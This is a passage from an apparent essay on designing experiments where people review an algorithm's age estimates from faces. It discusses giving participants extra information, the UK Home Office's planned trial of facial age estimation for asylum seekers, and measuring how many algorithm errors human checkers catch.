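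Experimenters can also give people information that the algorithm lacks, so that they can contribute something even when the algorithm is very accurate. This models a judge who knows about a threatened witness or a radiologist who has read the patient's history. Officials who must decide whether an asylum seeker who arrives alone is a child may soon be in this position. POST reports that the UK Home Office plans to test facial age estimation in 2026 and may use it as advice from 2027. Officials' own judgments are far from reliable, since 17% of the people they first assessed as adults in the second half of 2025 later turned out to be children.

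An age-guessing experiment could model these decisions by adding facts about each person, as a proxy for the bail judge's task would. The experimenter would still have to choose how informative the facts are, and that choice would determine how much people can gain, just as the choice of photographs does now.

Finally, an experimenter can accept that nobody will beat the algorithm and study how people behave. This models a person who must approve the decisions of a stronger system, perhaps because the law requires it. Average accuracy is a poor measure here, because a participant could get the best score by copying the algorithm's answers without looking at the cases. Better measures would be how many of the algorithm's errors people catch, how many of its correct answers they overturn, and whether they still examine the cases after a long run of good advice.

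These measurements take many more judgments. In a session of 160 faces, an algorithm that is right 95% of the time makes only eight errors. If a participant catches 30% of errors, the standard error of her measured catch rate is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 8) ≈ 16 percentage points

For an algorithm that is right 76% of the time and makes about 38 errors, it is about seven points. The experimenter could plant extra errors, but participants would then be checking a worse algorithm than the one they are meant to learn to oversee. They would also see errors more often than a real checker does, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.
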